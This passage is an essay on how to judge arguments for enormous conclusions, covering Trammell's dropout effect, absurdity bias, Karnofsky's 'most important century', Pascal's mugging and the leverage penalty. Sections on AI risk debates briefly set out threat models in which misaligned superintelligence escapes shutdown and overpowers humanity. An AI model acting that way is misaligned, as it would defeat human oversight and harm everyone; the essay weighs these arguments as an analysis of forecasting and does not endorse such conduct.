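People who believe an enormous conclusion often say that most of those who have looked into it properly agree with them. The economist Philip Trammell explains how this could be true even if the conclusion is false. People who find the first round of arguments unconvincing usually lose interest, so those who go on to the second round are mostly people who found the first convincing. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance, so different people drop out at different points.

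Suppose 1,000 people start listening to an argument with ten steps. Each step convinces 80% of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. About 134 people reach the tenth step, and 107 of them accept it. In a survey of everyone who heard the whole argument, 80% would agree with it. If all 1,000 had to hear every step, and their reactions to the steps were independent, only about 11% would accept them all.

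This process also makes the believers feel secure. Each of the 893 sceptics rejected a step that four in five of the people who heard it found convincing, so each objection looks to the believers like an elementary mistake. The later steps also receive less criticism, because most of the people who would have criticised them have already left.

Trammell's effect makes agreement among those who stayed weak evidence for such a conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since a true one with a long argument would lose listeners in the same way. To find out how persuasive the whole case is, someone would have to choose people without regard to their first reaction and pay them to work through all of it. Deferring to experts has the same problem whenever most of them took up the subject because they already believed the claim.

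### Size, strangeness or lack of skill

The size of the stakes plays no part in the Bayesian argument for learned helplessness. Velikovsky's chronology would change almost nobody's life if it were true, yet it is Alexander's main example of an argument to ignore. A large asteroid hitting the Earth would be an enormous event, but people can rely on astronomers who count asteroids and calculate their orbits to judge how likely it is. Whether listeners should let an argument move them depends on how well they, or someone they can identify and trust, can distinguish true claims of that kind from false ones.

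The strangeness of a conclusion matters only as a rough sign that a listener can't judge the argument for it. Alexander thinks uneducated people are right to reject any belief that sounds "weird", because otherwise politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue them into anything. But he points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. People who reject weird beliefs will keep believing whatever their neighbours already think, so the rule works well only if the neighbours are mostly right.

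The size of a conclusion could matter indirectly. Arguments about the far future usually have many steps and events rarely correct them, so false ones may convince people unusually often. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a test for such cases. He asks how hard it is to use a given style of argument to justify whatever someone had already decided for other reasons. He writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." A listener can apply the test by trying to construct an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. If appeals to the distant future can justify both speeding up AI and stopping it, such appeals should hardly move anyone towards either. The test detects a bad style of reasoning, whatever the size of the conclusion, so an argument about tomorrow's weather could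 fail it too.

### How unwelcome truths would spread

Alexander accepts that if nearly everybody ignored surprising arguments, few people would consider a surprising conclusion even if it were true. He writes that people without learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. He is glad that such people exist and that most people aren't like them.

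This view leaves a few people to listen to arguments on behalf of everyone else, and it works only if those few can eventually persuade the rest. In medicine they can, because a doctor who ignores one exciting study will accept a large body of evidence later. If an enormous conclusion is about the near future, there may not be time to build up such evidence. Alexander's estimate that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, is also only an impression.

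A law student who commented on the essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons and whom the student considered wrong about almost everything else. Alexander combines refusing to be argued out of ordinary moral beliefs with deferring to the educated consensus, but the two policies can conflict, and here only the first would have led to the right answer. Huemer makes an exception for experts who are more biased than ordinary people, but an ordinary person in the 1920s would have had trouble showing that the experts who supported sterilisation were.

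### Excessive modesty and the AI messiah

The social scientist Ryan Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, applied this kind of doubt to AI. He imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people haven't prepared, they will all die or worse, but if they have, they will enjoy heaven on Earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have the same form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because people have made many claims like these and so far all of them have been wrong. Surveys of experts from the community making the claim wouldn't change his mind much.

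He appeals to a long record of failed predictions. The Social Science Research Council describes a list of more than 200 public predictions by prominent people that the end of the world was near, mostly in connection with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such prediction about a 1 in 200 chance of being right, but evidence with a Bayes factor of 50 would raise that to about 20%. The list also couldn't have included a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

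One commenter replied that Briggs had chosen too narrow a reference class. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming and an Aztec scout who reported strange ships in 1519 would also have been predicting a sudden transformation, and both would have been right. Briggs answered that he meant only claims that a godlike being is coming and that the outcome will be heaven or ruin depending on how people prepare. He accepted that others might have detailed evidence about AI that outweighed the record, and said he mainly wanted to point out the resemblance.

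Another commenter, who was planning a career in AI safety, said that learned helplessness is often good but becomes absurd when people take it too far. Somebody who trusted only base rates and other people's opinions would think there was a one in three chance that they were asleep. They would also split their belief among religions in proportion to the number of followers, giving 31.1% to Christianity, 24.9% to Islam and 15.2% to Hinduism.

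The sleep example is a good objection to ignoring one's own evidence, but not to the Bayesian version of Alexander's view. Suppose people spend a third of their lives asleep, and only one sleeping moment in a thousand feels as clear and orderly as being awake. Someone having such a clear experience should then think there is about a 1 in 2,000 chance that they are asleep. Modesty would be excessive if it treated such experiences as equally common in sleep and in waking life. Religion is the harder example, because sincere and intelligent believers find incompatible doctrines convincing, just as Alexander did with his rival theories of the Flood.

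The commenter believed the warnings about AI, despite the poor record of similar claims, because the people working on them seemed to reason better than most: they practised calibration (matching their confidence to how often they turn out right), thought for longer and invited criticism. Members of many failed apocalyptic movements could have said something similar. The commenter anticipated this objection and replied that people can't always judge themselves as an outsider would without falling back into excessive modesty. That is fair, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to share the commenter's confidence, and because of Trammell's effect, neither does the group's agreement.

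Alexander guards against excessive modesty by applying the policy only to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his reasoning in most matters. This works well for ancient history, where finding several incompatible theories convincing had shown him how easily he was fooled. But nobody can check their record of judging whether a century decides the whole future. The nearest substitute is a record on smaller questions of the same kind, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year, and a listener without one has to guess which row of the table they belong in.

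## The view that doubting enormous conclusions is a bias

Scott Alexander distrusts the feeling that an argument is convincing, while Yudkowsky distrusts the feeling that a conclusion is too absurd to be true. If Yudkowsky is right, some people who reject enormous conclusions are making a mistake even when they see nothing wrong with their caution.

### What absurdity measures

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic, which is to reject whatever looks too unfamiliar. This usually works. For example, a story in which an egg unscrambles itself sounds absurd, and eggs don't unscramble themselves. But the heuristic depends on what the listener has experienced, and the world can contain things that no listener has experienced.

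Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the habit becomes a bias. Someone may know the underlying law, as when a physicist calculates that a helium balloon will rise, and still hesitate because objects don't normally fall upwards. People may also ignore statistics that conflict with a familiar rule. Or the familiar patterns may themselves change over the period in question, which he thinks happens to most of them within fifty years. Deeper laws last longer. He notes that none of the 20th century's surprises broke the conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. (A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as energy.)

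In his companion essay, *Stranger Than History*, he asks readers to imagine living in 1901 and having to choose between two sets of claims. One set is nonsense and includes a sky full of enormous floating spheres. The other is true and includes a universal speed limit of about 670 million miles per hour, near which lengths and times change. Someone judging by how the claims sounded would have had little chance of picking the true set.

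Readers replied that physicists had proposed by 1892 that moving objects shorten, so a specialist in 1901 might not have found the speed limit crazy. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that people have to study a subject in technical depth to judge what is possible, and that surface absurdity "counts for nothing".

That goes too far. As another reader objected, most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly, and Yudkowsky picked his examples knowing how the century turned out. Yudkowsky and the reader can both be right. Suppose 100 absurd-sounding events each have an independent 3% chance of happening in the coming century. Someone who doubts each one will be right about 97 times, but the chance that none of them happens is only about 5%. It is therefore reasonable to doubt any particular absurd forecast and still expect something absurd to happen.

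Yudkowsky also claims that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call forecasts absurd. For a yes-or-no question, "I don't know" means a credence of 50%. A standard way to compare forecasters is to multiply the probabilities each gave to what happened. Suppose a doubter gives ten claims a 1% chance each, and one comes true. The doubter scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9%. Someone who said 50% every time scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The doubter was badly overconfident, since saying 10% each time would have scored 3.9%, but still scored about nine times higher than the person who said 50%.

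The table shows how many "absurd" claims would have to come true before 50% was the better answer.

| Probability the doubter gives each claim | Share that must come true |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |

Yudkowsky doesn't count how many absurd-sounding forecasts came true, so he hasn't shown that the share was this high. But the table also shows how risky very low credences are. A person who gives claims a one-in-a-million chance can be right to doubt 94% of them and still score worse than someone who gives every claim a 50% chance.

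Strangeness is a better guide in fields that people have studied thoroughly. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic* grants that dismissing claims that sound absurd is normally very useful for detecting nonsense. A claim that sounds strange to an experienced builder usually conflicts with things builders have tried many times, so its strangeness is real evidence against it. Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, defends his mockery of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but only by assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Checking their past projects would still require assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Every argument eventually rests on an assumption that the arguer accepts because denying it seems absurd, so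 nobody can avoid the heuristic entirely.

Nobody has experience of how civilisations develop over thousands of years. A forecast about the whole future can therefore sound strange without conflicting with any body of evidence, though it may also have little evidence in its favour.

### Why every view of the future might be wild

In *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that every view of humanity's future is strange. He begins by observing that people or their descendants will probably be able to settle the galaxy eventually, and that no other species seems to have done it.

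If this happens soon, perhaps because AI makes productivity explode this century, then we live at the very start of the brief period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up, and we are among the first of a huge number of people who will ever exist. Karnofsky expects readers to think it more likely that he has delusions of grandeur than that he is right.

A more conservative person may think it will take 500 years, or even 100,000, to begin settling the galaxy, with many civilisations rising and falling on the way. That view still places us at the start of the galaxy's settlement, because 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a pixel on a 1,000-pixel-wide chart of the universe's 13.8 billion years.

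The remaining possibility is that it never happens. Settling other planets may be impossible, or nobody may want to do it. Humanity may die out and leave no intelligent machines behind. Aliens may get there first, although none seem to have done so yet. Or they may already be here and hiding, in which case they are leaving the energy of all the stars we can see untouched. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of these possibilities above 50%. But he finds it wild to be nearly certain that one of them is true, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of distant generations or the inevitability of extinction.

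He also describes situations that wouldn't be wild, such as living in a crowded galaxy with history books about its settlement, or in a world where space travel and computers looked permanently out of reach. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way towards a tamer view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

The word "wild" changes meaning partway through Karnofsky's argument. It first describes our position in history if people go on to settle the galaxy, and later describes the confidence of someone who is certain they never will. Someone who is 80% confident that they never will is not wild in the second sense, and thinks we are probably not at the start of a galactic expansion. Karnofsky can answer that this person still accepts a one in five chance of something astonishing. His argument therefore succeeds against people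 who dismiss the whole idea, but it doesn't establish which wild view is true.

As in Price's lottery, some ticket has to win, but the owner of any particular ticket has no reason to expect a prize. If we put the chance of eventual expansion at 45% and spread it evenly over the next 1,000 centuries, this century's share is about 1 in 2,200. Karnofsky's own figures for AI imply about 1 in 6, and the idea that every view is wild can't justify the difference.

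### Why present growth can't last

Karnofsky's argument about economic growth in *This Can't Go On* applies even if people never leave the solar system. He points out that people today are used to an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, but such growth is only a couple of centuries old. Like MacAskill, he compares the result of 2% annual growth with the number of atoms in the galaxy. After 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, but the Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light.

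Energy could run out sooner, because if its use grows by 2.3% a year, people will need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years. Faster economic growth would also reach the limit on atoms much earlier.

| Growth of the world economy | Longest it could last |
| --- | --- |
| 2% a year | about 8,200 years |
| Doubling every year | about 250 years |
| Doubling every month | about 20 years |

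Growth therefore has to fade, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in collapse. Unless civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, ours is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

Some readers answered that an economy can produce more value without using more matter, since people can always invent better things to do. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to imagine how far this could go. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person having a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach this value in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting that makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those years to become some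 20 billion times better. Karnofsky asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a few centuries old to last another 10,000 years, though he doesn't claim to prove that such growth is impossible.

Karnofsky argues convincingly that "this can't go on", but that is compatible with a dull future in which growth slowly fades. One commenter on his work noted that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but only about 3% after doubling three more times, whereas earlier in history growth had usually sped up over three doublings. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown was important. He thinks the long-run record makes an explosion plausible but doesn't strongly imply one, and that the evidence about AI takes him above 50% for this century.

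### Vague claims and special times

One critic of the series complains that Karnofsky keeps pointing out how special our time is without explaining why that makes transformative AI likely. An unusual century is evidence for a particular event only if the event happens more often in centuries unusual in that way. Karnofsky also writes that forecasts can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork, because we should be open to wacky changes. The critic replies that uncertainty about the date should make people as open to a very late arrival as to an early one.

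In a January 2026 discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, one participant suggested a way to supply the missing step. Superintelligence, on this view, is most likely to arrive in decades when AI is already making surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon, and much less likely to arrive before any such signs or centuries after them. If this is right, progress in AI makes the present special in a way that matters. Fast economic growth matters less directly, through the research it pays for.

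More basically, the critic complains that the main claim is too vague to test. Karnofsky says this "could" be the most important century and gives two meanings of "most important", but no measure for comparing centuries. He treats a view on which expansion takes 100,000 years as practically the same as his own, although the series is supposed to be about the next hundred. He also says he would still think the general idea importantly right if the title turned out to be wrong. Readers may agree with the loose version and think they have accepted a precise one.

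Karnofsky does give numbers for the claim itself and for transformative AI by 2036, 2060 and 2100. He told a commenter with a similar worry that he had considered milder wording, such as "extraordinarily important century", but thought it failed to convey how strong the claim was. This is a fair defence of the title, but a weaker one of the argument, because evidence that our era is unusual can seem to support a claim about our century. The AI forecasts don't have this problem, since anybody can check them when the dates arrive.

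### Whether "nothing will happen" needs evidence too

People who expect nothing enormous to happen are also making a forecast. Someone who gives a transformation a 1% chance is 99% confident that it won't happen, yet hardly anyone asks them for evidence.

This complaint came up repeatedly after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, which predicts that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and objected that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to critics of their work on AI who say it will destroy the world. A commenter objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should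 count.

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* is an attempt to put the burden on the other side. It has five premises:

- AI keeps getting better.
- Being more intelligent always helps.
- Nobody knows how to align AI with human values.
- Resources are finite, so AI will compete with people for them.
- Nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than people.

People who hold this view consider danger the ordinary conclusion and safety the extreme one. They argue that optimists picture a few scenarios, perhaps from films, and find each improbable, but overlook the vast number of other ways disaster could happen.

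A reader replied that everyone who reasons their way to a conclusion thinks it follows from the evidence, so by this standard nobody would find their own claim extraordinary. The premises also need defending. AI could keep improving without surpassing people soon, and many researchers would dispute that nobody knows how to align it. Even if each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance, all of them would hold only about a third of the time. That would be a terrible risk, but expecting AI to be safe still wouldn't be the extreme view.

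Doubters can make the opposite mistake. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the route to an AI disaster into five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods don't fix this, 40% that nobody shuts them down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then overpower humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6%. He considers even that an insane risk and wants the world to do much more about it.

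Max Harms, who researches alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He objects that almost anything looks improbable if you divide it into enough stages and give each a moderate probability, especially if you leave out other routes to the same result. The same method can also make doom look likely. A 99% chance that humanity survives any one year may sound like a modest figure, but multiplied over a hundred years it gives a 63% chance of doom. Neither result deserves much confidence unless its author has evidence for the individual probabilities.

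Harms also rejects the complaint that the book's evidence is inconclusive. He writes that this is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". In his view, if somebody starts with a credence of 1% and hears a weak argument, their low prior is keeping them doubtful, and they should say so. A commenter replied that if a leading expert writes a whole book without giving convincing evidence for a claim, that counts against the claim.

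Which of them is right depends on how likely good evidence would be if the claim were true. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 10% chance, and a book arguing for it would be convincing 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An unconvincing book then has a Bayes factor of 0.4/0.8, and should lower the reader's confidence to about 5%. If the 60% were only 25%, confidence should fall only to about 9.4%. Harms allows for this kind of update, but thinks it will be hard to get agreement about superintelligence before anyone builds it. If so, an unconvincing case should lower confidence in the claim only slightly, but the difficulty of getting agreement is no reason to believe the claim.

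There is also a good reason to ask more of people who predict a break with the past. The sceptic can point to a long record in which no technology has ended civilisation, while the worried person has to explain why the future will be different. But that record supports only limited confidence. By Laplace's rule, twenty decades of industrial technology without such a disaster still leave a 1 in 22 chance of one in the next decade. Most sceptics would think that far too high and would cite a longer record or a better comparison. That would be evidence for their forecast, and people who accuse them of uneven standards can fairly ask for no more.

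### What the bias charge has to show

To establish that doubting enormous conclusions is a bias, a critic has to show that doubters give such conclusions less credence than their own evidence supports. Showing that a doubted claim is true isn't enough, since somebody who doubted in 1901 that there was a universal speed limit may have judged the evidence they had perfectly well.

One way to look for this bias is to check whether a doubter's beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts all three of the probabilities that Karnofsky multiplies to get about one in six, but gives the whole sequence 1%, has contradicted themselves. They may have agreed to the first figure too readily, in which case they should lower it. But if they would accept the same multiplication when it led to a dull conclusion, the size of this one is probably affecting their judgement. A critic could test for that by asking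 for the three figures before revealing the conclusion.

Alexander suggests checking a doubter's calibration. If the things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing claims too soon. Five in 100 would also be evidence of this, because if 100 independent claims each had a 1% chance, five or more would come true only about once in 300 tries. Nobody can collect 100 results about which century decides the future, so the check has to use smaller claims. A person who judges those well could still be biased about the largest ones.

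## Pascal's mugging and the penalty on large stakes

Pascal's mugging is the problem that expected value seems to require acting on a very improbable claim if the promised or threatened outcome is large enough. People can't test their calibration on claims to which they give one chance in a quadrillion, because they would need to judge far more claims than anyone could in a lifetime. One proposed solution, the leverage penalty, treats the size of a conclusion as a direct reason to believe it less.

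The name comes from the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, he argued that believing in God is the best bet, which is a prudential reason to believe rather than a proof that God exists. A believer risks some hours in church and might gain an eternity in heaven, and any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. One common reply, which also appears in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else, so expected value no longer favours any of them.

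### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger says that unless he is given five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and four give an incomparably larger number. Suppose the probability that the stranger is telling the truth is written as a decimal point, followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability leaves it practically unchanged.

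Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI that strictly followed the calculation, since it would lack that instinct.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to deliver that, because he doubts the mugger has so much money.

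The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

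While the mugger was offering money, Pascal lowered his credence as the offer rose. He lost his wallet because he then assigned the same probability to every possible promise before hearing which one the mugger would make. A more careful Pascal would have kept lowering his credence, but he would need a reason to lower it as fast as the mugger could raise the offer.

### Why the sum has no answer

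Simplicity doesn't provide that reason. A standard way to set priors is to count the bits it takes to state a hypothesis precisely, for instance as a computer program, and to halve the prior for each bit. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits gets a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That would be enough to offset the stakes if a mugger offered to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, since describing his magical universe would surely take more than 332 bits.

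A googolplex is 10 raised to the power of a googol, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. The mugger's story would have to be around a googol bits long to bring the expected number of lives below one. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says this was the problem he had in mind, and that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show it, because he would happily give a stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having the powers the mugger claims.

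The difficulty remains even if no mugger appears, because expected value adds up every possibility. Suppose a series of hypotheses has priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If their payoffs are 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, the products of prior and payoff are 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, which sum to 3. If the payoffs are instead 3, 9, 27 and so on, the products are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A sequence of payoffs that includes numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3 grows vastly faster than that. An agent choosing between two actions would then have no finite totals to compare. Ordinary predictions don't have this problem, since no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1.

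Several readers of the 2007 post replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after taking the money, so the two possibilities cancel. But they cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. People who make threats are at least slightly more likely to harm someone who refuses than someone who pays, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in a googolplex would be enough to favor paying. Another reader pointed out that paying would attract more muggers. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but for anyone who takes the calculation literally, a lifetime of robberies is negligible compared with the threat.

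### Hanson's leverage penalty

A cruder solution is to treat events as less likely the more people they would hurt. Yudkowsky rejected this, using the example of the first nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths were improbable, because physical laws don't depend on how much harm results.

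In a comment on the same post, Hanson suggested instead penalising the chance that a given person can control what happens to so many others. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so almost all of them must be among the people affected rather than the one who decides.

Yudkowsky later turned this into a limit. Suppose that a person's fate can be settled on at most ten occasions, and that at most ten people can be responsible each time. Among X people there are then at most 100X places for someone to be responsible for someone else's fate. Anybody who is responsible for all X people takes up X of those places, so at most 100 people can be in that position. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/X. (The self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill used to count influential people, rests on the same idea of a random draw.)

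The physicists pass this test. About two billion people were alive at the time, so the penalty allows a prior of up to 1 in 20 million that a given person could decide the fate of them all. Anyone working on the bomb had more than enough evidence to overcome a prior that low.

With a prior of 1/X and evidence with a Bayes factor of B, the expected number of lives saved by paying the mugger is roughly

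(1/X) × B × X = B,

as long as the mugger is still very probably lying. The size of the offer has dropped out, and only the strength of the evidence matters. The table compares a fixed prior of 10⁻³⁰ for the mugger's story with the same prior divided by the number of lives.

| Lives offered | Expected lives saved, fixed prior | Expected lives saved, with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
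| 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |

The penalty doesn't work without the complexity prior. If every offer to save X lives had a probability of 1/X, each would be worth one expected life, so paying five dollars would still be worthwhile. The expected values of all such offers would also add up to 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. If the complexity prior applies as well, the terms in the earlier series become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum is 1 however large the payoffs are.

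Readers of the 2007 post soon noticed that the penalty doesn't cover every threat. The mugger could threaten to create an unimaginably large farm full of suffering pigs, or to kill one giant mind that mattered as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The penalty relies on a vast number of other people who could have been in the victim's position but weren't. If pigs matter morally but couldn't have been in that position, adding more of them raises the stakes without lowering the prior. The penalty would therefore have to count whatever the victim cares about, and Hanson's argument gives no reason for it to do so.

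### The Muggle

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a strict penalty makes some facts impossible to learn. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the victim gives this a prior of one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky. The victim agrees that the mugger has astonishing powers but still won't believe the offer, because no evidence could be strong enough. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of experience could provide a Bayes factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, while raising the offer to even odds would take a factor of about a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

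The Muggle later goes to work at a physics institute, where a colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computing and so create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so anyone alive today may influence whether they do. The Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong.

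This is a stronger case against the penalty than the hole in the sky, because nothing strange has happened. A physicist has rejected a well-confirmed theory because of what people might eventually do with it. Shulman makes the same kind of argument when he replies to Karnofsky that we shouldn't use a belief about charities to predict how long humanity will last.

Yudkowsky partly defends the penalty. If the gap in the sky has a Bayes factor of a billion, the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion, so the victim should pay while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. That is better than ignoring the sky, but he finds it suspiciously clever. He would instead stop trusting the prior. Someone who gave an event a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence for it of ten billion to one should suspect that the first number was badly wrong, or that the evidence is weaker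 than it looks, rather than just move to 10⁻⁹⁰.

That is sensible advice, but it is hard to express as a credence. If someone admits even one chance in a million that the penalty is the wrong way to set priors, their overall prior must be at least a millionth of what it would be without the penalty. A googolplex divided by a million is still enormous, so the mugger's argument works again. Yudkowsky avoids this by refusing to adjust the prior until somebody shows him the evidence. He admits that this is logically inconsistent, but defends it by arguing that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply.

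### A penalty that evidence can overcome

The numbers are much more manageable for a future the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky assumes, very roughly, that humanity could turn the galaxies within its reach into 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth, each for about a century at most. By his estimate, the penalty gives them a prior of around 10⁻⁶⁸ of being responsible for that whole future. Since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, reaching even odds takes about 226 bits of evidence.

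Yudkowsky thinks a person can get that much evidence by looking around a room. If only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries belong to people on early Earth, and only those people have experiences like ours, then our experiences are evidence that we are early humans, with a Bayes factor of about 10⁶⁹. The eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so 226 bits could arrive in less than a thousandth of a second. Being one of the 10,000 people, out of the 10¹¹, who do most to save the future adds only about 23 bits of improbability. On this view, people who accept that they are early humans have already accepted most of the improbability.

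But the calculation assumes the enormous future. Suppose we start with even odds between a history of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and one that ends with the 10¹¹ already lived. A random inhabitant of the short history is certain to be on early Earth, while a random inhabitant of the long one has a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of being there. Finding yourself on early Earth is therefore overwhelming evidence for the short history. Mogensen's calculation showed this effect, with nearly all the prior coming from futures that end with us. One reader of the 2007 post noted that Hanson's idea would require accepting the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument", on which our early place in history is evidence that few people will come after us.

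The penalty then cancels the stakes here too. A 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life has an expected value of 10¹¹ centuries, about as much as everyone so far has lived. So 226 bits of evidence can show that we are early humans if the future is enormous, but they can't show that it will be. People who reject the doomsday argument need a different penalty, or a reason to favour hypotheses with more people in them.

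### The devil's tickets

A penalty on priors also does nothing when the probabilities are already known. In a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Ten times as much life for a 0.1% risk seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues in the same way for 50,000 trades.

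| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement and multiplied the expected number of years by almost ten, but together the trades exchanged a certain year of life for almost nothing.

There are only three ways to respond. Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they take every trade and think the last ticket is better than the first. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better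 than C.

### What each way out costs

One way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose x happy years are worth x/(x + 100), so that 100 years are worth half the maximum and no lifespan reaches it. A person with these values would take the first five trades and refuse the sixth, giving up 900,000 additional years to avoid lowering the probability by 0.1%. They would also refuse the mugger, because a chance of one in 10 quadrillion can add at most 10⁻¹⁶ to the value of their life.

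That may be acceptable for one person's lifespan, but much less so for the number of lives saved. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the total would be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would barely matter. A limit also doesn't rule out betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite disprove a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the official history is true, the world is already near the limit and further benefits count for almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true could therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

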